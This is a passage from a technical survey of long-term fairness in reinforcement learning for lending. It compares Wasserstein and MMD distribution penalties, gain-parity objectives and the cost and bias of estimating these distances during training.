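The results depend heavily on the learning algorithm. LWAIL uses TD3, which learns from stored experience. Replacing TD3 with PPO lowered the average score from 99.1 to 24.9. The main fairness experiments on lending use PPO, so a witness reward might need a different algorithm there, or much more tuning. The embedding also doesn't help every method. Adding it to WDAIL, an earlier Wasserstein method that also uses the expert's actions, lowered that method's average from 89.9 to 53.0.

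Two further tests are relevant to lending, where outcomes are random and the groups can respond differently to the same decision. Yang and colleagues justify the embedding with a theorem that assumes an almost deterministic environment, so they also tested it with random noise added to the robots' actions. The average score fell from 95.8 to 92.3 with moderate noise, and to 46.2 at the highest noise level.

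They also had a HalfCheetah learner copy an expert whose torso was half as long. LWAIL scored 24.3, compared with 90.4 when the bodies matched. This is a poor result in absolute terms, though they call it robust because the best competing method scored 23.2. It suggests that matching another group's states may be hard when the two groups' dynamics differ, as they do in long-term fairness.

### When both distributions move

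LWAIL matches a learner to a fixed expert. With two groups, both state distributions change, so each update changes both the witness function and the other group's target. The penalty can also fall because the better-off group gets worse, which cannot happen with a recorded expert.

Some methods do train several policies at once on such rewards, but to make them visit different states. Zhu and colleagues describe one by He and colleagues (2022), which rewards each policy for visiting states far, in Wasserstein distance, from those its nearest neighbour visits. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) likewise uses the gradient of a diversity objective as a reward that changes during training. The reward can therefore be computed while all the distributions change, but separating policies is a different task from making them converge.

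Updating one group at a time would bring the problem closer to LWAIL's. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* updates one group's policy while holding the others fixed, using constraints on returns. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues also modify the reward, but not with a witness function. A witness reward has therefore not been tested directly in long-term fairness, and the evidence for it consists of a derivation and results from neighbouring fields.

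### Separate policies make the problem convex

If each group may have its own policy, every local optimum of the penalised problem is global when we write the problem in terms of occupancy measures. For any fixed function f, the difference between its averages under $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ is linear in the pair $(\rho_0,\rho_1)$. W1 and MMD are each the largest such difference over a set of functions, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. Returns are also linear in the occupancy measures, as are the equations that define each group's possible measures. Subtracting the penalty from the returns therefore gives a concave objective to maximise over a convex set.

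In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) solve such problems as a game. One player chooses a reward, such as the negative of a witness function, and the other uses reinforcement learning to find a good policy for it. Wasserstein imitation learning is a special case of their framework. They prove that the *average* of the policies' occupancy measures converges to a solution, and that in some problems no fixed reward would lead to that solution.

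The two-state example shows why a fixed reward can fail. At c = 10, the best solution gives both groups a share of 0.45. When the shares are equal, every 1-Lipschitz function is a witness, and the one that balances the game is 0.5 in high and 0 in low. This witness lowers group 0's incentive to 5 − 10 × 0.5 = 0. All policies for group 0 are then equally good, so maximising this reward need not produce a share of 0.45.

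The game can reach an average share of 0.45 by alternating between two policies. In five rounds out of eight, it uses one that brings group 0 into high as often as possible, with a share of 0.72, and in the other three it uses one that never does. If a lender implemented this average by drawing one policy for each person, three-eighths of group 0 would never reach high. Zahavy and colleagues give a formula that avoids this by turning the averaged occupancy measure into a single randomised policy. In each state, that policy takes each action in proportion to its average frequency there.

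Neural networks complicate the optimisation because training adjusts their weights, not the occupancy measures directly. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls this "hidden convexity" and notes that gradient methods can still reach a global optimum under suitable conditions. A large network trained on noisy estimates of the witness function may not meet those conditions.

### A shared policy can get stuck

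Requiring the same policy for both groups adds a condition for every state and action:

$$\rho_0(s,a)\,\mu_1(s)=\rho_1(s,a)\,\mu_0(s).$$

This multiplies unknowns together, so the set of possible pairs is generally no longer convex. The two groups can also be treated as one partially observable decision process, whose state includes group membership that the policy cannot observe. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) shows that hiding part of the state replaces the linear description of the possible occupancy measures with polynomial constraints. Local optima that are not global can then exist, and finding the best policy is NP-hard in general. The two-group special case may be easier, but such local optima can arise even in a very small problem.

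Suppose everyone starts in low, and people who reach high stay there. An approved loan always moves a group 0 borrower from low to high, but has only a 10% chance of doing so for a group 1 borrower. Refused applicants stay in low. The lender chooses one approval rate for everyone in low. Suppose also that γ = 0.9, c = 8 and the groups have equal weight.

| Approval rate in low | Group 0's share in high | Group 1's share in high | W1 | Penalised objective |
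|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 | −0.3 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.5 |

Approving everyone is the best shared policy, but refusing everyone is also a local optimum. The first few loans help group 0 much more than group 1, so they raise the penalty by more than they raise the returns. Gradient training that starts with an approval rate below about 7% would end up refusing everyone.

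Separate policies for each group would avoid this trap. The lender could approve all of group 1's applications and 10% of group 0's, which gives both groups a share of 0.47 and an objective of 4.7. But this would lower group 0's share from 0.90 and use group membership in individual lending decisions, which may be illegal.

Mixing shared policies restores convexity without using group membership. If the lender randomly assigns each person to a policy that always approves or one that always refuses, the objective rises linearly from 0 to 3.5 as the probability of assigning the approving policy grows. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* works with such distributions over policies, and its framework covers constraints that are linear, and sometimes convex, in the distribution. The lender would still have to find good shared policies to mix,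 and that search can get stuck in local optima.

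## Equalising returns or gains instead of state distributions

Some methods compare how much each group gains over time instead of which states it visits. Chi and colleagues, for example, define fairness as equal returns, although they pursue it by aligning features. Comparing gains directly requires only one number per group, which ordinary reinforcement learning can estimate, but groups that gain equally can stay as far apart as they began. Lear and Zhang, who wrote F-PPO with a third author, compared gains directly in 2025 with a criterion they call qualification gain parity.

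They contrast it with methods that add long-term fairness to the advantage, such as F-PPO. They argue for measuring the expected total change in people's qualifications under a policy, because this captures the cumulative impact of its decisions. They also wanted to analyse how long-term fairness interacts with fairness in each decision. They do not criticise W1 and use it to evaluate one version of their own method.

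### Improvement as a value function

A gain function g(x, x′) gives the value of moving from qualification level x to level x′. Lear and Zhang require only that gains add up, so the gain from 600 to 620 must equal the gain from 600 to 610 plus the gain from 610 to 620. The expected total gain of a person in group s who starts at x is

$$V_s^\pi(x)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}g(x_t,x_{t+1})\ \Big|\ x_1=x\Big].$$

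This is an ordinary value function with gains in place of the lender's rewards. Qualification gain parity holds if the two groups' averages are equal, that is, if

$$C=\mathbb{E}\big[V_{s^+}^\pi(x_1)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V_{s^-}^\pi(x_1)\big]=0,$$

where $s^+$ is the advantaged group and $s^-$ the disadvantaged one.

Because gains add up, we can write g(x, x′) as φ(x′) − φ(x), where φ(x) is the value of being at level x. The intermediate levels then cancel out of the sum, so a person's total gain depends only on the first and last levels. If φ is the credit score, and one group's average rises from 640 to 670 while the other's rises from 600 to 630, then C is zero but the groups are still 40 points apart.

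In their experiments, Lear and Zhang use the cube of the level, divided by a constant, because moving from advanced to expert takes more effort than moving from beginner to intermediate. Before the division, a move from level 1 to 2 is worth 7 and a move from 6 to 7 is worth 127. With this function, equal gains can narrow the gap in levels. If group 0 rises from level 5 to 6, it gains 91. A group that starts at level 2 must reach about 4.6 to gain as much, so the gap shrinks from 3 levels to 1.4.

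Cubing the level also favours risky lending. A borrower at level 2 gains 19 by moving up and loses only 7 by moving down. If this borrower has a 40% chance of repaying, the expected gain from a loan is +3.4, although the expected level falls by 0.2. Lear and Zhang's measure would therefore count the loan as an improvement, while a gain function proportional to the score would not. Liu and colleagues showed that loans of this kind lower a group's average score.

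### The penalty in PPO

Lear and Zhang add the squared gap to a version of PPO:

$$J=L^{\text{profit}}-\beta_{KL}L^{KL}-\beta_C\,\hat C^2.$$

The first term is the usual PPO estimate of how much the lender's profit improves, and the second keeps the new policy close to the old one. They estimate the gap from the decisions in a training batch:

$$\hat C=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{t\in s^+}\!\Big[\frac{\pi(d_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(d_t\mid x_t)}\,\hat Q_t\Big]-\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{t\in s^-}\!\Big[\frac{\pi(d_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(d_t\mid x_t)}\,\hat Q_t\Big].$$

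Here $d_t$ is the decision and $\hat Q_t$ is the estimated gain from that step onwards. The policy also takes the applicant's group as an input, which the notation omits. If the advantaged group is gaining more, the penalty makes decisions with large later gains more likely for the disadvantaged group and less likely for the advantaged one. It can therefore narrow the gap by reducing the advantaged group's gains, as a penalty on W1 can.

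This penalty needs a second value function but no critic, kernel or distance between states. It assigns credit better than F-PPO does because the immediate gain belongs to the applicant the lender has just approved or refused, and $\hat Q_t$ also includes gains at later steps.

The published estimate is flawed because it averages $\hat Q_t$ over all time steps instead of only the starting states. Suppose both groups gain 10 points over ten steps, so the true gap is zero, but group 0 gains them all in the first step and group 1 in the last. Group 0's remaining gain is 10 at the first step and zero afterwards, an average of 1, while group 1's is 10 at every step. The penalty would count this difference in timing as a gap of 9 points.

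The choice of qualification also matters. If the gain function used the ability to repay instead of the credit score, the lender would have to predict it for the people it refuses. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the measured gap in repayment ability then equals the true gap plus

$$r_1\epsilon_1-r_0\epsilon_0,$$

where $r_g$ is the share of group g that the lender refuses and $\epsilon_g$ is the average prediction error for those people. Suppose group 1's true repayment rate is 5 percentage points lower than group 0's. If the lender refuses half of group 1, overestimates their repayment rate by 10 points and makes no errors for group 0, the measured gap is zero. Training could reduce the measured gap through such errors without helping anyone.

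### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Lear and Zhang compare the real policy with two hypothetical ones to find out where a gap in gains comes from. The first refuses everybody. Under the second, people move between levels as they do under the real policy, but each step counts only the gain they would have made if refused. The table uses invented gains.

| Part of the gain | Group 0 | Group 1 | Difference |
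|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: gain if the lender refuses everybody | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Indirect: change in those no-loan gains because the policy has moved people to other levels | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Direct: extra gain from the loans themselves | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 12 | 18 |

The lender's policy cannot change the spurious difference of 6. The total gains would be equal only if the direct and indirect differences added up to −6, which would require the lender's decisions to benefit group 1 more than group 0.

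The published definitions of the decomposition can mislead anyone implementing it, because they use the advantaged group's value under the second hypothetical policy for both groups. Taken literally, they make the direct effect equal to the whole gap and make the indirect effect cancel the spurious one. Lear and Zhang's explanation and their later formula make clear that each group should have its own value.

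The later formula expresses the direct effect in terms of the *benefit* of a loan, Δ(x), which is the expected gain after approval minus the expected gain after refusal. The direct effect is the difference between the groups in the average of π(approve | x)Δ(x) over the states each group visits. If one loan raises a borrower's score and so improves the chance of repaying the next, the larger benefit of the second loan also counts as direct, even though it results partly from the first loan.

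Lear and Zhang found that training changed the direct effect more than the indirect one, and concluded that policy optimisation reduces immediate effects better than delayed ones. Their simulator makes this result likely. Scores drift up or down at random by an amount that does not depend on the current score, so if gains were proportional to the score, the indirect effect would be zero except at the ends of the scale. The indirect effect exists mainly because the gain function is cubic.

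The direct effect in this decomposition also depends on the distribution of visited states. *Benefit fairness* requires that people in different groups who would benefit equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one. If the groups visit states with the same distribution of benefits, this rule makes the direct effect zero. Otherwise, benefit fairness can conflict with a zero direct effect. Suppose a loan has a benefit of 0.8 for some people and 0.2 for others, and the lender approves everyone with the higher benefit and half of those with the lower one. If 72% of group 0 and 45% of group 1 have the higher benefit, the average direct gains are 0.60 and 0.42, even though the lender satisfies benefit fairness.

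### Results in simulated lending

Lear and Zhang tested two versions of their method. PPO-C uses the objective above, and PPO-Cb adds a penalty for violating benefit fairness. They ran both in three settings of the simulation with drifting scores that they had used to retest F-PPO. The first two settings take their repayment probabilities from Home Credit and Lending Club data. In the third, both groups start with the same scores, but the disadvantaged group's scores are more likely to drift down and less likely to drift up.

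The results appear as graphs, without a table of values. In all three settings, PPO-C and PPO-Cb had a smaller gap in gains than plain PPO, A-PPO and F-PPO-L (F-PPO without action massaging), which is unsurprising because only the new methods were trained on that gap. PPO-C's profits were competitive with the baselines'. PPO-Cb tended to earn less, but it made a respectable profit in the Lending Club setting, where A-PPO did poorly. PPO-Cb's gap was smaller than PPO-C's in the Home Credit setting and similar in the other two. Raising the weight on benefit fairness from 0 to 2 made the groups' lending rates more balanced in the Lending Club setting.

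In the comparison where their methods also achieved a smaller W1 than F-PPO-L, Lear and Zhang corrected for the groups' different starting points. They imagined an earlier step at which both groups had the same distribution of qualifications, and counted the move from there to each group's real starting distribution as a gain. They estimated this gain with a causal model that predicts what each person's qualifications would have been in either group.

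If both groups have the same gain function, as in these experiments, the correction equals the difference between the groups' average φ at the start, which the designer can calculate from the data without a causal model. The corrected gap is then the difference between their average φ at the end. In the example with averages of 640 and 600, this gap is still 40 after both groups gain 30 points, so group 1 has to gain 40 points more than group 0 to close it.

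The corrected method therefore compares positions again, but using one function instead of the whole class of functions that defines W1. The corrected gap is zero when the distributions are equal, but it can also be zero when they differ.

### Other constraints on rewards and visits

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues correct the rewards, and optionally the scores that the lender sees, instead of penalising the gap in returns. Their method, Bisimulator, learns the corrections by comparing people who have the same rank in their respective groups. With PPO, it ended with a W1 of 2.24 between the groups' credit scores, compared with 3.02 for plain PPO, and its average return was 7% lower (3,583 compared with 3,869). A version that corrected only the reward reached 2.22, so the improvement does not come from altering the scores that the lender sees. These results show that a method can bring simulated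 groups closer together without penalising the distance between their state distributions.

Comparing every pair of groups becomes impractical when there are many overlapping groups. Ten yes-or-no attributes can define 1,024 intersectional groups, which would require 523,776 pairwise distances. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* instead sets a minimum reward for each group. Its algorithm, FairFictRL, uses a "regulator" that repeatedly finds the group furthest below its minimum and gives that group's reward more weight. A standard learning algorithm then finds the best policy for the new weights. In a small network problem with rewards of 0.1 to 0.3 per step, every group reached the required average of 0.04 within a few iterations. That test had only three groups, which did not overlap, so it is weak evidence of how the algorithm performs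 with hundreds.

The paper also argues for maximising the lowest group reward instead of equalising rewards. If some policy gives every group a reward of c, a policy that maximises the lowest reward must give even the worst-off group at least c, so no group does worse than it would under equal rewards.

*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong when a method penalises the reward gap directly. Agents were trained to collect berries in a game where half of them could move only every second turn. The paper's method, Fair-PPO, penalises differences between fast and slow agents in past rewards and in predicted future rewards. It reduced the disparity by up to 50–60%, but in the setting with the lowest disparity, fast agents lost 56% of their reward and slow agents lost 53%. The paper defines disparity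 as a difference in rewards, so halving everyone's reward would also halve the disparity. Much of the measured improvement may therefore have come from the overall fall in rewards.

The penalty on past rewards, as published, has no gradient that could change the policy, because recorded rewards are fixed numbers. Lear and Zhang avoid this problem by multiplying estimated gains by the policy's probability ratio. Fair-PPO's code probably does something similar, because training with the past-reward term alone still changed the results.

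An older approach constrains the visited states without comparing distributions. In *Long-Term Resource Allocation Fairness in Average Markov Decision Process (AMDP) Environment*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2022) require a policy to spend at least a chosen share of its time in each state, measured over the long run without discounting. This adds one linear constraint per state to the usual linear programme. In their three-state example, the best unconstrained policy spends 9.1% of its time in the third state and earns an average reward of 0.526. With a minimum of 25% for that state, their algorithm approached both the required share and the highest reward possible under the constraint. Higher minimums reduced the reward.

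In the two-state lending example, a designer could require group 1 to spend at least 60% of its time in the high state. A lender could not meet this requirement by holding group 0 back. But somebody has to choose the minimum, and it may be unachievable. Ghalme and colleagues also assume that people can eventually move between any two states under every policy, which excludes traps such as inescapable debt.

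### Averages or whole distributions

Groups with equal averages can still have very different outcomes within them. Suppose everybody in group 0 is at level 4, while half of group 1 is at level 1 and half at level 5. With Lear and Zhang's cubic function, the averages before scaling are 64 and 63, so even the corrected gap is close to zero. But W1 is 2 levels, because half of group 1 is three levels away from group 0 and the other half is one level away.

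*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, which limits the gap between the groups' mean scores, acknowledges this weakness and suggests basing a stronger requirement on the total variation or earth mover's distance (another name for W1). Its results show when the choice of measure matters less. In a simulation with a million people and 100 steps, a policy that lends to people whose scores it expects to rise reduced the gap in means and earned more than the other policies tested, including two with fairness constraints. The paper explains that scores have a maximum, so the groups' distributions converge along with their means as members of both groups approach it. However, the theory does not cover lending to people whose scores would be expected to fall. If they remain at the bottom while everybody else rises, the mean will be a poor guide to their scores.

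Matching distributions avoids the need to choose the right reward, and it also protects against uses of the score that the designer did not foresee. In the example with levels 1, 4 and 5, a landlord who accepts tenants at level 3 or above would accept all of group 0 and half of group 1, even though the gap in the gain measure is almost zero. With identical distributions, the landlord would accept the same share of each group.

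The usual objection to matching state distributions is that it may remove differences that don't affect anyone's welfare, such as viewers' different tastes in films. In lending, one group might contain more farmers, who borrow in spring and repay after the harvest. If the state includes outstanding balances, a W1 penalty would push the lender to change when it lends to farmers, which could hurt the farmers and reduce the lender's profit.

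A designer could leave the balance out of the distance, but would then have to decide that credit scores matter and seasonal balances do not. Matching distributions was appealing partly because it avoided such decisions. Choosing a gain function is still harder, because it requires deciding how much a move from level 1 to 2 is worth compared with a move from 6 to 7.

A middle course is to choose several functions and penalise the largest gap between groups on any of them. A lender could use the average score, the share of people below level 3 and the share with unpaid debts. This penalty is an IPM over a short list of functions, so it would detect the half of group 1 at level 1 but would not penalise the farmers' seasonal balances. It would miss any harm the designer had not thought to include, and each function would need its own value estimate during training.

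## What each distance costs to estimate during training

Training with a W1 or MMD penalty requires estimating the distance between two groups' state distributions from samples, often thousands of times in one run. For a single feature, such as a credit score, W1 is quick to compute and fairly accurate. With dozens of features, estimating W1 directly is slow, and sampling error inflates the estimate badly. The alternatives are MMD, which needs far fewer samples but can give a very weak training signal, and a learned critic, which is harder to train.

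### Time and memory

The table compares eight estimators for n samples from each group, each with d features. The growth rates leave out constant factors.

| Estimator | Time | Memory | Sampling error | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact transport | $n^3\log n$ | $n^2$ | about $n^{-1/d}$ | Far too high on small samples |
| Sorting, one feature | $n\log n$ | $n$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | Covers only one feature |
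| Sinkhorn | $n^2$ per iteration | $n^2$ | $n^{-1/2}$, but larger with less smoothing | Choosing the amount of smoothing |
| Sliced W1, L directions | $Ldn + Ln\log n$ | $Ln$ | $n^{-1/2}$, plus error from the random directions | Dilutes differences in a few features |
| Learned critic | n × network size, per update | Network and batch | Depends on the network | Slope limit, lag, number of updates |
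| MMD, all pairs | $dn^2$ | $n^2$, or less in blocks | $n^{-1/2}$ | Kernel and bandwidth |
| MMD, linear time | $dn$ | $d$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | Very noisy once the groups are close |
| MMD, D random features | $Ddn$ | $Dd$ | $n^{-1/2}$, plus $D^{-1/2}$ | Ignores some differences |

Computing the exact Wasserstein distance requires solving a linear programme over every possible pairing of samples from the two groups. At the rate that Zhu and colleagues give, 10,000 samples per group would take roughly nine trillion operations. They also describe a newer method, HiRef, whose running time grows almost linearly with the number of samples. It requires distances with a low-rank structure and two datasets of equal size, so a designer would have to discard data from the larger group.

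With one feature, the optimal transport plan pairs people by rank, matching the lowest score in one group with the lowest in the other, and so on upwards. Ye, Hanasusanto and Xie (2024), in *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance*, use this fact to compare how much utility different groups get from a decision. For yes-or-no outcomes, their measure equals the gap in rates between the groups. Although this distance is easy to compute, they prove that finding the decision that minimises it is NP-hard in general, even when utility is a linear function of the decision.

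Sinkhorn's method adds an entropy term to the transport problem and solves it by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of an n-by-n table. Under the guarantee that Zhu and colleagues cite, halving the error tolerance takes about four times as much computation.

The sliced distance projects the samples onto L random lines, sorts them along each line to compute a one-dimensional distance, and averages these distances. Most random lines are nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so with 88 features, a shift in one of them shrinks to about 8.5% of its size in the average. A larger penalty weight can offset this shrinkage for a simple shift, but more complicated differences in one feature may be masked by the other 87.

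Linear-time MMD uses each sample in only one comparison instead of comparing all pairs. In the two-state example, where the squared MMD is 0.057, the linear-time estimate has a standard error of about 0.006 with 10,000 samples per group, only twice that of the all-pairs estimate. But if both groups spend 0.72 of their time in the high state, the true value is zero, and the linear-time estimate is typically off by 0.0045 while the all-pairs estimate is off by 0.00004. The linear-time estimate therefore becomes too noisy to measure the remaining gap as training brings the groups closer together.

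Random-feature MMD replaces the kernel with D random cosine waves and compares the groups' averages of each wave. If the waves stay the same throughout training, a policy can lower the estimate by equalising only those D averages. Drawing new waves at each step prevents this.

### The cost of one alignment step

Chi and colleagues use the all-pairs estimate with eight bandwidths. With 10,000 samples per group, there are about 100 million ordered pairs within each group and 100 million between the groups. Eight bandwidths bring the total to 2.4 billion kernel evaluations per alignment step, or about 9.6 trillion in a run with 4,000 alignment steps.

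The batch size is an assumption, because Chi and colleagues list a "sample batch size" of 1,000 and an "update batch size" of 10,000 but do not say which one the alignment step uses. If it uses 1,000 samples per group, the number of evaluations falls to 24 million. If the 10,000 samples cover both groups together, it is 600 million.

Even the largest of these figures is manageable, because all eight kernels use the same distances. Computing 300 million distances between vectors of 88 numbers takes about 26 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics card can do in well under a second. Memory is the tighter limit, because storing the distances and all eight sets of similarities for the gradient calculation takes about 11 gigabytes unless the program works through the pairs in blocks.

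Using a critic can be as fast as computing MMD. A network with two layers of 300 units and 88 inputs has about 117,000 weights, so one forward pass over 20,000 samples takes 2.3 billion multiplications. Several updates, each with a backward pass and a gradient penalty, would take about as much computation as the MMD step. With 1,000 samples per group, MMD clearly takes less, because its computation scales with the square of the batch size while the critic's scales linearly. MMD also requires no training, which is a more important advantage than its speed on small batches.

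### Why W1 needs so many samples

A sample estimate of W1 depends on how close each person is to a similar person in the other group. In d dimensions, halving the radius of a ball around a person divides its volume by $2^d$. Finding a neighbour at half the distance therefore takes about $2^d$ times as much data, so the error falls only as $n^{-1/d}$, where n is the number of samples.

Chi's film states have 88 dimensions. In the worst case, halving the error in the estimated Wasserstein distance would take $2^{88}$ times as much data, or about 3 × 10²⁶ times. It would take 64 times as much for DeepLF's six features, and four times as much for a single credit score.

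The error also makes identical groups look different. Suppose all 88 features are independent standard normals in both groups. Two random people are about 13 units apart, and even the nearest of 10,000 people in the other group is usually about 10 units away. Exact transport would therefore give a distance of about 10 or more, although the true distance is zero.

The effect is milder in one dimension but still matters for small windows of data. F-PPO computes W1 from the last 300 loan applicants. Two groups of 150 drawn from the same normal distribution of scores, with a standard deviation of 100 points, would appear about 15 points apart.

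States often vary in fewer ways than they have features. After one recommendation, for example, a user's state in Chi's simulator depends on only one film and one rating. If the states lie near a surface with k dimensions, the error in the W1 estimate falls as $n^{-1/k}$, so with k = 4, halving it takes 16 times the data. A designer can estimate k by splitting one group at random and measuring W1 between the halves. If quadrupling the sample cuts that distance by about 30%, k is effectively 4.

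Unlike the Wasserstein distance, MMD does not become harder to estimate as states gain features, because it compares averages. With a Gaussian kernel, each sample corresponds to a vector of length 1 in the kernel's function space, and MMD is the distance between the two groups' average vectors. An average of n independent vectors of length 1 is typically within $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its true value, however many features the states have, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

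### When MMD's signal is weak

A small sampling error is useful only if the difference between the groups is larger than the error. In the example with 88 normal features, a bandwidth of 1 or less gives practically every pair of people a similarity of zero, so six of Chi's eight bandwidths would contribute nothing. At the typical distance of 13, a bandwidth of 5 gives a similarity of 0.03, and a bandwidth of 10 gives 0.41.

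A common rule is to set the bandwidth to the median distance between samples, which is about 13 here. With learned features, this rule also stops MMD from falling when all the features shrink together, because the bandwidth shrinks too.

The squared MMD remains small even then. If the groups differ by a quarter of a standard deviation in one feature and are identical in the other 87, W1 is 0.25 but the squared MMD is only 0.0002. With 10,000 independent samples per group, the noise is about a tenth of that value, so training can still use the signal, but the designer has to raise the penalty weight to compensate. If the states consisted of that one feature alone, the same rule would give a squared MMD of about 0.01, fifty times as much.

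A wide bandwidth also makes MMD depend mainly on the groups' averages. Suppose everyone in group 0 has a score level of 3. In the table, group 1 is either entirely at level 5 or split evenly between levels 1 and 5.

| Group 1 | W1 | MMD, h = 1 | MMD, h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at level 5 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.20 |
| Half at level 1, half at level 5 | 2 | 1.11 | 0.03 |

With a bandwidth of 10, splitting the group cuts MMD by more than 80%, although everyone in it is still two levels away from group 0. A lender that cares about people at the bottom would need a bandwidth of at most a few levels.

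*BRAC+* (2021) gives an example of this weakness in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from recorded data and a penalty keeps its actions close to the recorded ones. A KL divergence penalty generally worked better than an MMD penalty. On two datasets that mixed the behaviour of a mediocre policy and an expert, the MMD version did no better than copying the data. The paper attributes this to the recorded actions forming separate clusters, with MMD giving low penalties to actions outside them.

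Combining several bandwidths reduces the risk of choosing a bad one, provided that they cover the distances that actually occur.

### Small groups

The sampling error of MMD depends on $\sqrt{1/n_0+1/n_1}$, where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of samples from the two groups, so most of the error comes from the smaller group. With 10,000 samples from one group and 1,000 from the other, the error is about 1.7 times the error with 5,500 from each. Unlimited data on the larger group would reduce the error by only 5%. In the example with 88 features, if the smaller group has only 100 people, the noise is more than twice the signal of 0.0002.

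Drawing equally large batches from both groups does not solve this if the same people appear repeatedly. If Chi and colleagues cut the women's data in MovieLens, about 137 women remained for training. A batch of 10,000 states represents about 313 episodes, or more than two per woman, so the number of independent samples is much closer to 137 than to 10,000.

Sampling several states from the same person can also bias an MMD estimate that is unbiased for independent samples. About one in 137 pairs of women's states would come from the same woman. If the kernel similarity of those pairs is 0.2 higher on average than that of pairs from different women, they raise the estimated squared MMD by 0.0015, seven times the signal. Leaving out all pairs from the same person would remove this bias.

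A shuffle test shows how much of a measured distance is noise, and it works with any estimator. The designer randomly reassigns the group labels, keeping the group sizes fixed and each person's states together, then measures the distance again. If the real labels give about the same distance as the shuffled ones, further training on the penalty would mostly fit noise.

### What Sinkhorn's smoothing changes

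The Sinkhorn distance includes an entropy term, multiplied by the smoothing strength ε. This term makes the distance faster to compute, but it also makes the distance between identical groups greater than zero. The usual correction subtracts half of each group's distance to itself, which gives the Sinkhorn divergence. The table shows both versions for the two-state example, where W1 is 0.27.

| Smoothing ε | Sinkhorn distance | Distance if both groups have a share of 0.72 | Sinkhorn divergence |
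|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The correction makes the distance between identical groups exactly zero, but it does not recover W1. With strong smoothing, the divergence behaves more like a squared MMD.

Zhu and colleagues warn that without the correction, the penalty keeps changing the distributions after they match. In the two-state example with ε = 0.5, if group 0's share in the high state stays at 0.72 and training changes only group 1's, the uncorrected distance is lowest when group 1's share is 0.79. Training would therefore move group 1's share past group 0's. If both shares can change, the distance is lowest when everybody is in the same state. DeepLF approximates W1 with the Sinkhorn distance, so unless its code applies the correction, its penalty also favours making people within each group more alike.

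Zhu and colleagues recommend choosing ε in proportion to a typical distance between samples, such as the median. If ε is too small, the method becomes slow and numerically unstable. If it is too large, the smoothing hides the differences the designer wanted to measure. When the distributions change gradually, starting each calculation from the previous solution saves time.

### Biased gradients and outdated critics

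Even a small error in the distance can lead to a wrong update. The theory behind C51, an early method for learning the whole distribution of returns, used the Wasserstein distance. *Flow Models for Unbounded and Geometry-Aware Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that C51's developers trained it with KL divergence instead because Wasserstein gradients computed from samples are biased.

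In the two-state example, suppose group 0's share in the high state is 0.72 and each training step draws one person from each group. If group 1's share is q, the two people are in different states with probability 0.72(1 − q) + 0.28q. This probability falls as q rises, so training on the sampled distance pushes q to 1 instead of 0.72. With ten people per group, the q that minimises the expected sampled distance is about 0.74, and with a hundred it is very close to 0.72. The bias fades quickly here because there are only two states, but with 88 features it would persist in much larger batches. The all-pairs estimate of squared MMD has unbiased gradients at any batch size, as long as the samples are independent.

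A critic has a similar problem if it overfits a small batch. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise against a critic that is very large relative to the batch. Training the critic on one batch and updating the policy or features on another would also help.

The critic also has to be updated as the policy changes. Suppose it has learned to assign 1 to high and 0 to low while the groups' shares in high are 0.72 and 0.45, and a large policy update then raises group 1's share from 0.45 to 0.80. W1 is now 0.08, but the old critic estimates it as 0.72 − 0.80 = −0.08. Raising group 1's share further would lower this estimate, so training will push the groups apart until the critic is corrected. This can happen even though a critic that obeys the slope limit never overestimates W1, which is the maximum estimate over all such critics.

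Updating the critic more often reduces its lag but takes more time. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that three critic updates per training iteration worked better than one. Yang and colleagues' imitation method trains the critic before imitation begins and then only once every fixed number of steps. MMD has no such lag because its witness function is computed directly from the current batch, although that batch may contain old experience.

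The gradient penalty adds an error that changes during training, because the critic overstates W1 by a larger percentage when the groups' features are further apart, as calculated earlier for DQN-WASS. The fairness penalty is then stronger than intended, and no fixed weight can correct this. Wu and colleagues use a gradient penalty weight of 5, half that of DQN-WASS, so the overstatement would be twice as large.

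### Evidence from training

In the most direct comparison of the two distances, Wu and colleagues tested both within one offline reinforcement learning algorithm. They used four simulated robots and five datasets for each, with a million recorded steps per dataset. The penalty measured how far the policy's actions had moved from the recorded actions, using MMD, W1 with a critic, or KL divergence computed in two ways. For each version and robot, they tried six learning rates and five penalty strengths. No distance was consistently better or worse than the others.

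The versions with a critic were more sensitive to their settings, possibly because two networks were training against each other, so they needed more tuning. This fits the finding that DQN-MMD trained more stably than DQN-WASS.

Wu and colleagues also warn against reusing one distance's settings for another. Using the settings that suited MMD for the KL penalty would have led them to conclude wrongly that KL was worse. They tried penalty strengths from 3 to 300 for MMD and from 0.3 to 30 for W1. The same caution applies to comparing DQN-MMD with DQN-WASS at equal update ratios.

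Setting a threshold for MMD was no easier than setting a penalty weight. BEAR, an earlier method, raised its penalty weight whenever MMD exceeded a threshold. Wu and colleagues found that the policy almost never met the recommended threshold, so the weight kept growing. A fixed weight worked slightly better. A regulator who required the MMD between two groups to stay below some number could face the same difficulty.

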